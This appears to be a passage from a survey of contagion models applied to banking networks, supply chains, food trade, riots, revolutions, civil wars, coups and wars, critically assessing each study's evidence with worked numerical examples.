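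In the 2011 European stress test data, the highest β was about 0.43. If each bank has a 1 percent chance of failing on its own, links between banks add at most 0.01/0.57, or 1.75 percent, to expected losses. If bankruptcy costs destroy another half unit of value for every unit of unpaid debt, the limit rises to 4.2 percent.

The limit is low partly because failures are rare in normal times. If each bank had a 20 percent chance of failing on its own, as some may have had in late 2008, the limit without bankruptcy costs would be 35 percent. The proof also excludes very heavy-tailed loss distributions. Still, calculating the limit requires only each bank's own accounts, not a map of the network, so it avoids the weakest part of the evidence behind DebtRank.

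The limit is also compatible with the rare but total crises in Gai and Kapadia's model, because such crises can have little effect on an average. A collapse that costs 100 times the usual yearly loss but happens once in 10,000 years adds only 1 percent to expected losses. A regulator concerned with average losses could interpret this calculation differently from one who wants to prevent the collapse whatever the cost.

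Glasserman and Young concluded that unpaid loans alone do not produce large effects. The other channels they named were fire sales, a general reluctance to lend after one bank's failure raises doubts about others, and lost confidence in a bank that has not failed. Lost confidence causes losses because when a borrower looks less likely to repay, the market value of its debts falls, and lenders that value their assets at market prices must record the loss immediately. Glasserman and Young cite an estimate by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, that about two-thirds of the losses attributed to counterparty credit risk in the crisis came from such revaluations and a third from defaults.

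A run is different because it requires lenders or depositors to withdraw their money. Iyer and Peydro's study of an Indian bank failure suggests that knowing the links between banks can help predict where a run will start. This knowledge helps much less with fire sales and lost confidence, which can hurt any bank that owns the same assets as the failed bank or looks similar to it, even if the two had no dealings. Falling prices can also cost the banks far more than the first bank lost.

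### Government debt and shared holdings

In the eurozone crisis of 2010 to 2012, many banks held bonds from the same troubled governments. *Systemic stress test model for shared portfolio networks* (2021) links the largest holders of Greek, Irish, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish government debt through the bonds they shared, so losses can spread as in a fire sale.

The study found that the network was mostly stable before the crisis, so shocks caused no major losses, but it became unstable during the crisis. In the unstable state, even some of the smaller holders had a significant effect on the network. The simulation matched the real course of events closely, and better than most models in this field can. But its parameters came from the same crisis. Applying the model with the same parameters to a later fall in bond prices would be a stricter test.

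### Crises as infections

In three papers, Olena Kostylenko, Helena Sofia Rodrigues and Delfim Torres treated financial crises as a disease that spreads among banks and countries. They used Kermack and McKendrick's SIR model, in which infected nodes become immune when they recover.

Kostylenko, Rodrigues and Torres (2019), in *The spread of a financial virus through Europe and beyond*, took 16 developed countries at the end of 2012 and assumed that one of them could not pay its foreign debts. Its infection rate was its share of all the debts in the sample. Its recovery rate came from its credit rating, converted to a score C between 0 and 100:

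recovery rate = 1/(101 − C)

On average, a country with a perfect score recovers in one step, and one with a score of 50 recovers in 51. The crisis lasted 281 steps when Portugal was the first country infected. When it started in the United States, it peaked after two steps and ended after 15, and when it started in Switzerland, it did not spread.

The formula does not tie a credit rating to the length of a crisis. A rating describes how likely a borrower is to repay, not how long it will take to recover if it defaults. The formula also has no unit of time. A step is an arbitrary "day" in the 2019 paper, while *The risk of contagion spreading and its optimal control in the economy* (Kostylenko, Rodrigues and Torres, 2018) applies the same formula to 13 countries and measures time in months. The same rating can therefore imply a recovery within a day or within a month.

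Once a crisis has started, the rates of the country where it began apply to all the others, so that country's credit rating matters a great deal. If the crisis begins in Portugal, Germany recovers as slowly as Portugal. Suppose one country owes 1 percent of all the debts and has a score of 50, while another owes 25 percent and has a score of 100. With 15 other countries to infect, the smaller debtor causes 15 × 0.01 × 51, or about 7.7, new crises at the start, and the larger debtor causes 15 × 0.25 × 1, or about 3.8, so the smaller debtor looks about twice as dangerous because of its rating.

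The 2018 paper also calculates the reproduction number as the infection rate divided by the recovery rate, and treats countries with a value below 1 as harmless. But its equations count whole countries, and 12 of them are healthy at the start, so the initial number of new infections is 12 times that ratio. A ratio of 0.5 would mean six new crises instead of half of one.

*Banking risk as an epidemiological model* (Kostylenko, Rodrigues and Torres, 2017) models the 169 largest European banks, using rates that another group had estimated from simulations. Of its three crises, the one that started at a Portuguese bank was the mildest and ended within half a year, while one that started at a British bank lasted about three years. The 2019 paper, which models countries instead of banks, places Portugal in the group with the longest crises and Britain in the group that recovers almost at once.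 Both papers use data for 2012. Although their nodes differ, such a complete reversal suggests that the results depend more on where the rates came from than on how crises spread.

None of the three papers compares its results with a real crisis. The 2019 paper checks a network simulation against the SIR equations, which shows only that two versions of the same model agree. The 2018 paper nevertheless concludes that its approach "describes well the reality of the world economy". Its recommendation of central bank support is similarly weak, because the model simply adds the support to the recovery rate. In the 2017 paper, a bank that gets full support recovers within about a day on average, however large its losses.

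The assumption of immunity also fits badly. Kostylenko and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that a country's financial system stays resistant only briefly before becoming susceptible again, which would be a reason to use an SIS model. The model here reduces the known amounts of debt, the best feature of the data, to a single infection rate that doesn't show who owes money to whom.

The earlier *Worldwide spreading of economic crisis* (Garas, Argyrakis and colleagues, 2010) kept more of that detail. It also used an SIR model, but the chance of infection depended on the strength of the economic ties between each pair of countries and on the strength of the country at risk. Garas and colleagues built one network from large companies' ownership of foreign subsidiaries and another from trade. In the model, a crisis could spread around the world from the United States, but also from a much smaller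 economy such as Belgium. Only six of the 12 countries they identified as most central were large economies.

A country's position in a corporate ownership network may well matter as much as its size. But ownership is a weaker channel for crises than unpaid debt, since a Belgian company's Polish subsidiary may go on trading normally when Belgium is in recession. The model requires a rate at which crises spread through ownership links. Ownership data don't provide that rate, and it can't be inferred from stock markets falling together, for the reasons Forbes and Rigobon gave.

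### Missing parts

Supply chain links are as definite as loans, and natural disasters provide better experiments than most financial crises. The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 struck north-eastern Japan but left most of the country's factories undamaged. In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021) used pre-disaster records of which Japanese firms bought from which others. They compared firms outside the stricken area that had a supplier or customer inside it with firms that had neither.

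Over the following year, sales growth was three to four percentage points lower among the stricken firms' direct customers, and about three points lower among their direct suppliers, than among the comparison firms. Firms further along the supply chain also suffered. Using a model of the whole economy, the researchers estimated that the disaster and its spread through supply chains cut Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year.

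This is some of the strongest evidence for contagion in this field, because the links were recorded beforehand and a nationwide problem, such as the power shortages after the Fukushima accident, would have affected both groups of firms. The total for the whole economy is less certain than the comparison between firms because it relies on assumptions about how easily firms can replace what they usually buy.

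Those assumptions matter more for goods than for loans. Suppose a factory makes cars worth 20,000 each, and each car needs a part that costs 50. If ten parts fail to arrive, the missing parts are worth only 500, but the factory makes ten fewer cars, worth 200,000. By contrast, a bank that loses a loan of 500 loses only that amount. The factory depends on the part much as a power station depends on its computer, but spare parts in a warehouse or a second supplier can prevent the whole loss.

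In *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2022) used value-added tax records to reconstruct the supply links between 91,595 Hungarian firms, then simulated the failure of each firm to find which would do the most damage. They found that 32 firms (0.035 percent) could each affect about 23 percent of national production, while 99.8 percent of firms could each affect less than 1 percent. Size did not explain the difference, because a fairly small firm could be among the most dangerous if it supplied something essential to a large one.

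The tax records show who paid whom but not what they bought, so the researchers had to infer from a supplier's industry whether its customers could manage without it. The 23 percent figure is closer to a worst case for the first weeks than to a forecast, because customers would start looking for other suppliers at once. The analysis does identify firms worth inspecting, and an inspector could ask those firms whether a replacement exists.

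### Food and blocked routes

Food shortages are easy to trace through trade because people can eat only what has been grown. Burkholz and Schweitzer (2019), in *International crop trade networks*, modelled trade in maize, rice, soy and wheat among 176 countries over 21 years. In their model, a country with a shortage makes up for it by exporting less, which leaves its customers short, and they cut their own exports in turn. They found that the trade networks had become more prone to such cascades as more countries came to act as producers or intermediaries.

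Suppose country X normally sells 20 units of wheat to Y, and Y sells 15 to Z. If X loses 10 units of its harvest and cuts its exports to 10, Y cuts its own exports from 15 to 5. Z has no exports to cut, so it bears the full 10-unit shortage. The model can therefore identify countries at risk from a harvest failure in a country they have never bought from.

This holds only if governments cut exports by exactly as much as they need. If Y fears that worse is to come and bans all exports, Z is 15 units short while Y has 5 more than it normally consumes. The ban makes Z's shortage 50% larger than the harvest failure that started the cascade. A country with 10 units in storage, however, could end the cascade at the first step.

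The harm from a blocked shipping route depends partly on whether ships have another way around. Verschuur, Lumma and Hall (2025), in *Systemic impacts of disruptions at maritime chokepoints*, assessed the risk to trade at narrow passages such as the Suez Canal and the Strait of Hormuz from dangers that include conflict, piracy and storms. A ship that can't use Suez can sail around Africa, so its cargo arrives late and costs more. A tanker inside the Persian Gulf has no other way out by sea if Hormuz is closed. A model that treats both passages as links that are either open or shut would miss this difference. A tariff makes a link more expensive without shutting it, and may increase trade with other countries as buyers switch to them.

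Closure rates estimated from past data are also more reliable for storms than for blockades, tariffs and sanctions, because governments impose the latter deliberately and often target the link that their opponent will find hardest to replace.

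## The spread of riots, coups and wars

If political violence spreads, it does so through news, example, weapons and the movement of people. Loans and shipments leave a record of what passed from one node to the next, but researchers usually have to infer the contagion of violence from the dates and places of events. Riots are the most like an infection, because many people each take part for a short time and the police may record thousands of incidents. Coups and wars between states are less like one, because they are much rarer and small groups of people decide on them.

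### Riots as epidemics

Burbeck, Raine and Stark (1978), in *The dynamics of riot growth*, applied the mathematics of epidemics to the riots in Los Angeles in 1965, Detroit in 1967 and Washington in 1968. Their model is a version of SIR. Infected people are rioting, susceptible people might still join, and recovered people have gone home and stay there. The available records list incidents such as fires and looted shops, so the model assumes that the number of incidents is proportional to the number of rioters. Caroca, Cartes and colleagues (2020), in *The anatomy of the 2019 Chilean social unrest*, give the equations as

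dλ/dt = βσλ − ωλ

dσ/dt = −βσλ

Here λ is the current level of rioting, in incidents per day, and σ is the number of incidents that people who haven't yet joined could add. Each incident draws in new rioters at a rate that depends on β, and rioters leave at rate ω.

Rioting grows as long as βσ is greater than ω, so it requires both a trigger and enough people ready to join. This fits Caroca and colleagues' observation that many police killings and similar incidents lead to no riot. Once few such people remain, rioting declines exponentially. It fell by about 63 percent every 8 hours in Los Angeles, every 12 hours in Washington and every 20 hours in Detroit.

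Caroca and colleagues applied the same model to Chile. In October 2019 the Santiago metro raised its fare by 30 pesos, less than five US cents, and the protests that followed turned into riots on the 18th. The police counted 350 serious incidents on the 21st alone. The researchers fitted the model to eight waves of riots over the next five months. At the start of the first wave, each incident led to about 5.9 others, and the later waves had similar values.

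The curves match the daily counts closely, but each wave has its own five free parameters. The first six waves happened within about 50 days, so the researchers fitted 30 parameters to about 50 daily counts.

The waves also cast doubt on the assumption that rioters who go home stay there. With the fitted values, the first wave leaves less than one of its 489 potential incidents unused. Eight days later, the second wave starts with a new pool of 124. Some rioters in the second wave had probably rioted the week before and returned after a rest, as people can in an SIS model. Others may have lived in different cities, which the national totals can't show. Caroca and colleagues noticed that violence tended to peak on Fridays and suggested adding a regular boost to the pool.

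They also calculated that the police could have prevented the first wave by cutting the average duration of an incident to less than 8 hours. They started from a duration of 1.3 days, although the fitted rate for that wave implies 1.9 days. The target doesn't carry over to other places, because Los Angeles had a major riot in 1965 with a duration of about 8 hours. Tougher policing could also make more people want to join, an effect the model leaves out because it treats β and ω as separate numbers. Apparent police brutality had set off most of the earlier riots that Caroca and colleagues discuss.

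### Why a close fit proves little

Models of riots often fit extremely well because researchers commonly plot the running total of events. This total can never fall, and it forms an S shape whenever events become more frequent and then rarer, whether or not the riots spread by contagion. Myers and Oliver (1999), in *The Opposing Forces Diffusion Model*, cite a test in which even a straight line reached an r² of 0.85 to 0.95 on such curves, where 1 is a perfect fit. They consider anything below 0.98 very poor for these curves.

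Myers and Oliver re-examined a model that Pitcher, Hamblin and Miller had published in 1978, which had fitted 25 data sets with a median r² of 0.995. When they fitted it to records of lynchings in the United States, the r² was 0.999, yet the model put the peak six years too late. In the model, every wave peaks when 37 percent of its events have happened, but the lynchings had peaked at about 25 percent. Myers and Oliver instead proposed a model in which provocation and repression both spread by contagion. They also stressed that imitation needn't be irrational, as when civil rights activists copied one another's sit-ins because the sit-ins were working.

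Another test for contagion looks at how unevenly riots are distributed over time. If riots happen independently at a constant rate, the number per month follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. Contagion clusters riots and raises the variance. In *Riot Contagion in Latin America, 1949-1963*, Govea and West (1981) compared riots in 14 countries with a Poisson distribution and with a version that allows for contagion, and found evidence of contagion in six.

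However, changing conditions can produce the same bunching. Suppose a country averages one riot a month in good times and five in bad times, and half of all months are bad. Even if the riots never influence one another, the monthly count has a mean of 3 and a variance of 7. A researcher who looked only at the monthly totals might conclude that riots were contagious when a recession had caused the bunching.

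### The 2005 riots in France

The French riots of 2005 provide better evidence because researchers know where, as well as when, each incident took place. On 27 October, two teenagers died while hiding from the police in an electricity substation in Clichy-sous-Bois, a poor suburb of Paris. Riots began there the same day and reached more than 800 municipalities in three weeks. *Epidemiological modeling of the 2005 French riots* (Bonnasse-Gahot, Berestycki and colleagues, 2017) used 44 days of daily national police reports. About 70 percent of the incidents were vehicles set on fire.

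A separate epidemic curve for each municipality would have required 4,265 fitted numbers, and it would also have needed a separate trigger in each place. Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues instead linked all the places in one model with a single trigger at Clichy-sous-Bois. For place k,

dλₖ/dt = σₖΨ(Λₖ) − ωλₖ

dσₖ/dt = −σₖΨ(Λₖ)

Λₖ is the amount of rioting as people in place k perceive it. It adds up the incidents everywhere in the country and gives less weight to distant ones. The function Ψ converts this total into the chance that a potential rioter joins. The initial number of potential rioters is proportional to the number of men aged 16 to 24 who had left school without a diploma.

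In the model fitted to the Paris region, an incident 10 kilometres away has 0.8 percent of the weight of one in the same town, and an incident 50 kilometres away has 0.3 percent. Nobody joins the riots until the weighted total passes 0.06 incidents a day. A quiet town therefore stays quiet until places 10 kilometres away together have about seven incidents a day.

Once a town has its own riot, further incidents soon make little difference. A potential rioter's daily chance of joining is 44 percent when the weighted total of incidents is one, 58 percent when it is two, and never more than 63 percent. This differs from the infection rule, in which every infected neighbour adds the same amount. It also differs from a threshold like those in Granovetter's crowd, because almost any visible rioting is enough to start people joining.

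The simplest version of the model has six fitted numbers, the Paris-region version has eight, and the national version has nine. The researchers had more freedom to fit the data than these totals reflect, because they also tried several formulas for distance and several choices for the pool of potential rioters, and kept those that fitted best. In the national version, they gave three of the 93 départements their own rates of joining after seeing that the common rate fitted them badly. One was the département that includes Marseille, where the model had predicted too much rioting.

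Even so, the evidence that distance mattered is very strong. Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues compared the national model with a version in which rioting elsewhere in France had the same influence at any distance. By their figures, the model with distance had a log-likelihood about 220 higher, with one extra fitted parameter. In the global risk network, including the links between risks had raised the log-likelihood by 4.5. Without distance, the model predicted that riots would peak everywhere at the same time, but the real riots peaked first around Paris and later elsewhere. Among the more active départements, the correlation between predicted and actual peak dates was 0.77, so the model accounts for about 60 percent of the variation in their timing.

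The model also passed a small test on data it had not used. It predicted noticeable rioting in Fleury-Mérogis, a municipality outside the area covered by the police reports. The researchers then found news reports that a kindergarten there had been burned down on 6 November.

A single national cause, such as anger at the government, would not by itself explain why the riots moved outwards from one suburb. But the version of the model without distance also contained contagion, so the comparison doesn't directly test contagion against a common cause. A stricter test would compare the contagion model with one in which each region reacts to the same news at its own speed, without influence from its neighbours. Some places also reacted to other events. Argenteuil rioted earlier than the model predicted. Two days before the deaths, the interior minister had made a speech there that many residents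 found provocative.

The rioters mostly stayed in their own neighbourhoods. The unrest spread from town to town as people heard about riots nearby, saw a group in action and joined in. A model based on the number of rioters fitted the data much better than one based on the share of potential local rioters who were rioting, perhaps because each person in a larger crowd is less likely to be arrested. Riots differ in this way from many diseases, whose spread depends on the proportion of a person's contacts who are infected.

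The 2011 London riots spread differently. Caroca and colleagues report that rioters travel to their targets in a model by Toby Davies and others, and that places near underground stations were more likely to be looted. Closing stations might therefore have reduced looting in London, but it would have done little in the French suburbs.

It is unclear whether distance still matters as much as it did in 2005, when Facebook was a year old. *City riots fed by transnational and trans-topic web-of-influence* (2025) connects city riots to online networks that span countries and topics, and *Modelling the spillover from online engagement to offline protest* (2025) treats online activity as a possible contributor to street protest. If people mainly follow distant events online, a model of today's riots may need links between online communities as well as between neighbouring towns.

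### A model of revolution

Lang and De Sterck (2012), in *The Arab Spring*, modelled the revolutions of 2011 with one equation for the share of the population that is protesting, r:

dr/dt = c₁v(1 − r) − c₂pr

The first term describes people joining the protest, and the second describes the police clearing protesters away. Each has an on-off switch. The switch v in the first term is on only when the protest is large enough for the public to notice despite censorship, and p in the second is on only while the protest is small enough for the police to handle. Lang and De Sterck set c₁ so that 90 percent of the population would join within a month if nobody stopped them, and c₂ so that the police could clear 90 percent of protesters in a day.

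Lang and De Sterck used Tunisia as an example. Mohamed Bouazizi, a street vendor, set himself on fire in the town of Sidi Bouzid on 17 December 2010 and died on 5 January. They assumed that his self-immolation and his death each brought an extra 2.1 percent of the population onto the streets, and that the police could handle up to 5 percent.

If the public notices a protest only when it passes 4 percent, both protests die out. If social media lower that figure to 2 percent, the first protest is just large enough to attract more people. It grows to 3.2 percent, where arrests balance new arrivals, and stays there. The second protest then raises the total to 5.3 percent, which is more than the police can handle, and the revolution succeeds. If the police could handle up to 6 percent, the total would fall back to 3.2 percent. A government can therefore look secure until shortly before it falls,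 because the first protest changes little that an observer could see.

This is closer to a threshold model than an infection model. Once the public has noticed the protest, the rate at which people join doesn't depend on how many are already protesting. The model also assumes that everyone privately wants the government removed.

The model greatly overestimates the number of protesters in Tunisia. With these values, more than half the population would have been protesting by 14 January, when President Ben Ali fled. The largest protest in Lang and De Sterck's timeline took place six weeks later and had at least 100,000 people, about 1 percent of the population. They chose the sizes of the two shocks themselves and compared only the general shape of the result with a chart of how often Tunisian blogs discussed politics.

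Lang and De Sterck's model doesn't test whether the revolution spread from Tunisia to Egypt. They assumed that the news from Tunisia had made Egyptians more enthusiastic and protests more visible, and changed the rates for Egypt accordingly.

### Civil wars and their neighbours

Civil wars often occur close together. The wars in Liberia and Sierra Leone contributed to each other in the 1990s. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, armed groups crossed into Zaire among more than a million refugees, and war broke out there two years later. But neighbouring countries tend to have similar incomes, governments and histories, so their wars might have clustered without any contagion.

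Buhaug and Gleditsch (2008), in *Contagion or Confusion?*, tested both explanations. They found that a war nearby raised a country's risk of war by more than the country's own characteristics could explain. How exposed a country was to the fighting didn't seem to matter, but ethnic ties to a group involved in the neighbouring war did. The effect came mainly from separatist wars.

The finding about ethnic ties is stronger evidence for contagion than the clustering alone. A regional drought or a fall in the price of an export could start wars in several neighbouring countries, but there is no obvious reason why these wars would be more likely in countries whose people have ethnic ties to the fighters next door. Countries without such ties serve as a rough comparison group, much like placebo links. The comparison isn't perfect, because an ethnic group that lives on both sides of a border may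 have the same grievance in both countries, and that grievance may cause both rebellions.

Refugees are another possible channel. Salehyan and Gleditsch (2006), in *Refugees and the spread of civil war*, found that countries with refugees from neighbouring states were more likely to experience violence. Refugees can change a country's ethnic balance and compete with residents for work, and rebels can use refugee networks to move weapons and recruits. Salehyan and Gleditsch also pointed out that the vast majority of refugees never take part in violence, so treating refugees as infected people would be a serious mistake. Refugees also flee the worst wars, which may spread for other reasons. Separating the effect of refugees from the effect of a war's severity would require comparing equally severe wars that produced different numbers of refugees.

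*A Dynamic Model of the Spread of Intrastate War* (Fisunoğlu, 2019) turns these ideas into equations based loosely on SIR. In the model, country A is at war and its neighbour B is at peace. War in A and refugees from A both increase conflict in B, and each strengthens the effect of the other. Conflict damages the economy, which makes further conflict more likely. Prosperous and democratic countries attract more refugees but also resist conflict better. Fisunoğlu compares a government's *political capacity*, its ability to obtain resources from its population, to an immune system.

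The comparison with immunity works only under some conditions. In the equations, government capacity strengthens the effects of a country's other characteristics. It increases the protection that democracy and a good economy provide, but it also increases the harm from inequality. A capable government in a poor, unequal dictatorship could therefore make conflict worse.

Fisunoğlu ran the model on hypothetical pairs of countries with theoretical parameters, and the results mostly matched his expectations. This shows that the theory is consistent, but not how often refugees spread wars, because the model assumes that they do. Two countries are also too few to produce an epidemic threshold. The model is better suited to comparing possible policies, if someone first estimates its parameters from real wars.

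In *A theory of regional conflict complexes*, Silve and Verdier (2018) proposed that neighbouring countries can settle into more than one stable situation. For example, suppose rebels in each of two countries can afford to fight only if a war next door keeps weapons cheap. Neither group can start a war while both countries are at peace, but once both are at war, each war keeps the other going. If a mediator ends only one war, it will probably start again, because the other war still keeps weapons cheap. Ending both at once could produce a lasting peace, even if nothing else about the countries changes. The SIS model with equal contacts would not capture this possibility.

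### Cities that flip between war and peace

Aquino, Guo and Wilson (2019), in *Nonlinear Dynamic Models of Conflict via Multiplexed Interaction Networks*, built two stable states into each node. Their nodes are 7,323 cities, and each city has a level of well-being x. Without outside influence,

dx/dτ = (1 − x)(1 + x)x

A city with x above zero moves towards 1 (peace), and a city with x below zero moves towards −1 (war). Other cities can push it from one state to the other. A steady push towards war has no lasting effect on a city at peace unless it exceeds about 0.38. Above that level the peaceful state disappears and the city falls into war, where it stays after the push ends. The model's state therefore depends on its past, like that of the networks that flip between working and failed.

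The links connect cities up to 500 kilometres apart. An ally at peace pushes a city towards peace, while an ally at war pushes it towards war, as does any enemy, even one at peace. Aquino and colleagues counted two countries as enemies if they had neither a treaty nor an arms trade, although they acknowledged that hostility was hard to infer. They also assumed that religious differences strengthen the push towards war and religious similarity the push towards peace. These are strong assumptions. Two countries may have no treaty simply because they have little to do with each other, and many civil wars are fought between people of the same religion.

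The researchers compared the model with more than 180,000 violent incidents between 2002 and 2016. They reported an F1 score of 0.78 to 0.92 for predicting changes between war and peace. The F1 score combines the share of predicted cases that were correct with the share of actual cases that the model predicted. If 1,000 cities are at war and the model predicts war in 1,000 cities, 850 of them correctly, both shares are 85 percent and the F1 score is 0.85.

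This score is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons. Aquino and colleagues counted a city as at war if more than 40 incidents a year happened within 500 kilometres of it, an area larger than France. Two cities 50 kilometres apart share 94 percent of that area, so they will nearly always have the same label, whether or not violence spreads between them. The model also uses the current state of neighbouring cities as an input, so its input already reflects many of the incidents that determine a city's own label. A real forecast could use only data from earlier years.

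A forecaster would also want to know how much data on neighbours' violence improves predictions. Most wars continue from one year to the next. If 90 percent of the cities at war stay at war, and as many cities enter war as leave it, predicting no change gives an F1 score of 0.90 for which cities are at war. The same forecast would miss every change, so predictions of change need a separate score, which isn't directly comparable with the first. The clearest test would be to make two sets of forecasts from the same past records, one with the neighbours' violence and one without, and compare them only on which cities enter or leave war.

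The choice of links matters in all these studies. Zhukov and Stewart (2012), in *Choosing Your Neighbors*, argue that researchers should decide what kind of space countries occupy, and how to define distance in it, before refining their measurements. Britain and France, for instance, are neighbours if the rule is being within 500 kilometres of each other, but not if it is sharing a land border in Europe. A study that finds no contagion across borders could have missed contagion between allies or former colonies.

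### Coups and changes of regime

*Are Coups Really Contagious?* (Miller, Joseph and Ohl, 2018) found little evidence that a coup in one country makes coups elsewhere more likely. It used *extreme bounds analysis*, which repeats a calculation with many different combinations of control variables to see whether the result depends on which ones are included. Coups can still look contagious when several happen close together, as they did after the paper was published, when soldiers seized power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon between 2020 and 2023.

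This seems plausible because officers planning a coup mainly need to know whether other units in their own army will join them or resist. They learn little about that from a successful coup abroad, which may also prompt their own president to replace suspect commanders. Protesters learn more from events abroad, since a large crowd in a similar country suggests that many people at home may be ready to protest too.

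The recent African coups don't necessarily contradict the result. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger were all fighting jihadist groups that operated across their shared borders, and soldiers in all three countries blamed their governments for the lack of security. The insurgency had spread from Mali to its neighbours. The spread of one kind of event can therefore be a common cause of another kind in several countries, and a model that includes only coups would wrongly attribute the pattern to coups spreading from one country to the next.

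The *domino theory*, which influenced American policy during the Cold War, held that if one country became communist, its neighbours would follow. The same reasoning later appeared in hopes that democracy would spread. *The Democratic Domino Theory* (Leeson and Dean, 2009) tested it on more than 130 countries between 1850 and 2000 and found a small effect. A country's level of democracy changes by about 11 percent of the average change among its neighbours.

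Suppose a country has five neighbours and one of them gains 10 points on a 20-point scale of democracy. The five gain 2 points on average, which raises the country's own score by 0.22. If a second country also has five neighbours, and the first country is the only one of them to change, the second gains about 0.005 points, so the effect has practically disappeared after two steps.

Contagion of this size also adds little to a shock that affects a whole region. In the equation from Manski's reflection problem, an influence of 0.11 turns a direct gain of 1 point in every country into a total gain of 1/(1 − 0.11), or 1.12 points. In 1989, communist governments fell across eastern Europe within months. They influenced one another, but they had all depended on the Soviet army, which would no longer rescue them. If the usual 11 percent applied, the change in Soviet policy would explain far more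 of the outcome than the example of neighbouring countries. It may not have applied, since an average over 150 years can hide a few periods of much stronger contagion.

### Wars between states

Unlike catching a disease, entering a war between states is usually a government's decision. War can spread when other countries join one already under way, as many did after 1914, or when one war makes a separate war nearby more likely. If every country that entered a world war were counted as a new case, one or two events would make war look extremely contagious.

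Most and Starr (1980), in *Diffusion, Reinforcement, Geopolitics, and the Spread of War*, separated a war's effect on other countries from its effect on the country that fought it. A war may draw in neighbours or deter them from fighting, and it may leave the country that fought it eager for another war or weary of fighting. The distinction affects which epidemic model fits, because war-weariness works like temporary immunity. In data for 1946 to 1965, they found signs that having a neighbour at war made a new war more likely.

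In *The Epidemiology of War*, Houweling and Siccama (1985) extended the question to the years 1816 to 1980. They applied a type of test that epidemiologists use to find disease clusters, and found that wars broke out closer together in space and time than chance would explain. The simplest test of this type counts pairs. A record of 100 wars contains 4,950 pairs. If 10 percent of the pairs are close in space and 5 percent are close in time, about 25 should be close in both if the two are unrelated. A much larger number would suggest that one war makes another nearby more likely soon afterwards.

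Regions that are always violent and decades that are violent everywhere don't distort the test's results, but a cause that affects one region for a limited time can. The decline of the Ottoman Empire, for example, left territory in the Balkans that several states wanted, and they fought two wars over it in 1912 and 1913. These wars are close in both space and time. The second partly resulted from the first, because the victors disagreed about how to divide the land, but the empire's weakness was a cause of both.

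Simulations don't resolve the question either. Fisunoğlu describes a model by Kelly Kadera that covers both civil and interstate wars and includes ways for war to spread, barriers such as neutrality agreements, and the cost of military spending. In all 50 of her simulated cases, the amount of war settled at a level above zero. That result depends on the model's assumptions about how war spreads, and measuring the actual rates of spread would require historical data.

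### How strong the neighbour effects are

The studies measure different things, so their results can't be ranked on one scale. The table lists the size of each effect where available.

| Event | Channel | Neighbour effect | Common causes controlled for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riots in France, 2005 | News and example | An incident 10 km away has 0.8% of the weight of a local one | Partly: local deprivation, but not regional shocks |
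| Revolution in Tunisia | Visible protest | Assumed, not measured | No |
| Civil war | Ethnic ties | Higher risk, mainly from separatist wars | Partly: measured country characteristics |
| Civil war | Refugees | Higher risk | Partly |
| Coups | Example of a coup abroad | Little or none | Largely: many sets of controls |
| Level of democracy | Neighbours' level | 11% of their average change | Partly |
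| Interstate war | Shared borders and nearness | More wars than chance explains | Mostly not |

For planning, the more useful quantity is the number of new events that each event causes. In an invented example, a civil war lasts eight years and the country has four peaceful neighbours, each with a normal risk of civil war of 1.5 percent a year. If a war next door doubles that risk, the war causes an extra 8 × 4 × 0.015, or about 0.48, wars among its neighbours. This is below the epidemic threshold of 1, so contagion alone can't keep civil war going in the region. A war next door would have to roughly triple the risk to reach the threshold.

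As in the earlier example of recessions below the threshold, contagion would cause nearly half of all wars. Each war that starts independently would lead to an average of 0.48 others, those would lead to 0.48 × 0.48 more, and so on, for a total of about 1.9 wars including the first. If mediators could shorten the average war from eight years to four, each war would cause 0.24 others and the total would fall to 1.3. Ending a war early would therefore protect neighbouring countries even if nobody knew whether the risk spread through refugees, weapons or imitation.

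## Actors who anticipate and retaliate, and losses that do not heal

The civil war example assumed that a war next door doubles a country's risk whatever its government does. But the government may respond by closing the border, sending troops or opening talks with its own rebels. Similarly, banks lend less to partners they start to doubt, and people stay at home during an epidemic. A spreading model with fixed rates leaves out these reactions and can mislead even when it fits the data well.

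### Contacts that change with the danger

Bizyaeva, Ordorica Arango and colleagues (2023), in *Active risk aversion in SIS epidemics on networks*, added this kind of reaction to the SIS model. Each population reduces its contacts as it perceives more infection. For a single population in which everyone has k contacts, the share infected, x, and the perceived share, s, follow

dx/dt = βk·a(s)·x(1 − x) − δx

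τ ds/dt = x − s

Here a(s) is the contact rate as a fraction of its normal level, and τ is the delay before news of infections gets through.

In the earlier example of countries with ten trading partners each, a spreading rate of 0.02 and a recovery rate of 0.1 kept half the countries in recession. If countries cut their trade in proportion to the share they believe to be in recession, then a(s) = 1 − s. At the steady level the perceived share equals the true share, x, so 0.2(1 − x)² = 0.1 and 29 percent of countries are in recession.

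Caution doesn't change the epidemic threshold in this model, because people have normal contact when nobody is infected. Reacting to an outbreak can therefore make it smaller but can't stop it from taking hold. Bizyaeva and colleagues proved that caution lowers the steady level of infection in networks where every population has the same number of contacts, and their simulations suggest that it also does so in less regular networks.

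Fitting the plain SIS model to these cautious countries would give the wrong policy advice. With 29 percent of countries in recession, the model implies a reproduction number of 1/(1 − 0.29), or 1.41, when the true value is 2. A government using that estimate would expect a 30 percent cut in the spreading rate to end the recessions, since 1.41 × 0.7 is just below 1. But countries would trade more as recessions became rarer, and 15 percent of them would still be in recession.

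In the network version, each population also observes infection levels in certain others, which need not be the ones it has contact with. Bizyaeva and colleagues found that when each population observed too few others, infection could settle at very different levels across populations, even though all had the same rates and number of contacts.

In a simplified example, two groups of countries, A and B, trade equally with everyone, but each gets news only about the other. The reproduction number is 4, and a group cuts its contacts by 90 percent if it learns that more than 30 percent of the other group is in recession. In one stable outcome, 59 percent of A and 12 percent of B are in recession. B has cut its contacts because of the recessions in A. A still trades normally because B is below the 30 percent threshold, even though A needs caution more.

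People also copy one another's attitudes to danger. Ordorica Arango, Bizyaeva and colleagues (2024), in *Opinion-driven risk perception and reaction in SIS epidemics*, gave the population an opinion o, which runs from −1 (avoid all contact) to 1 (double it):

dx/dt = β(1 + o)x(1 − x) − δx

τ do/dt = −o + tanh[(u + gx + ho²)o]

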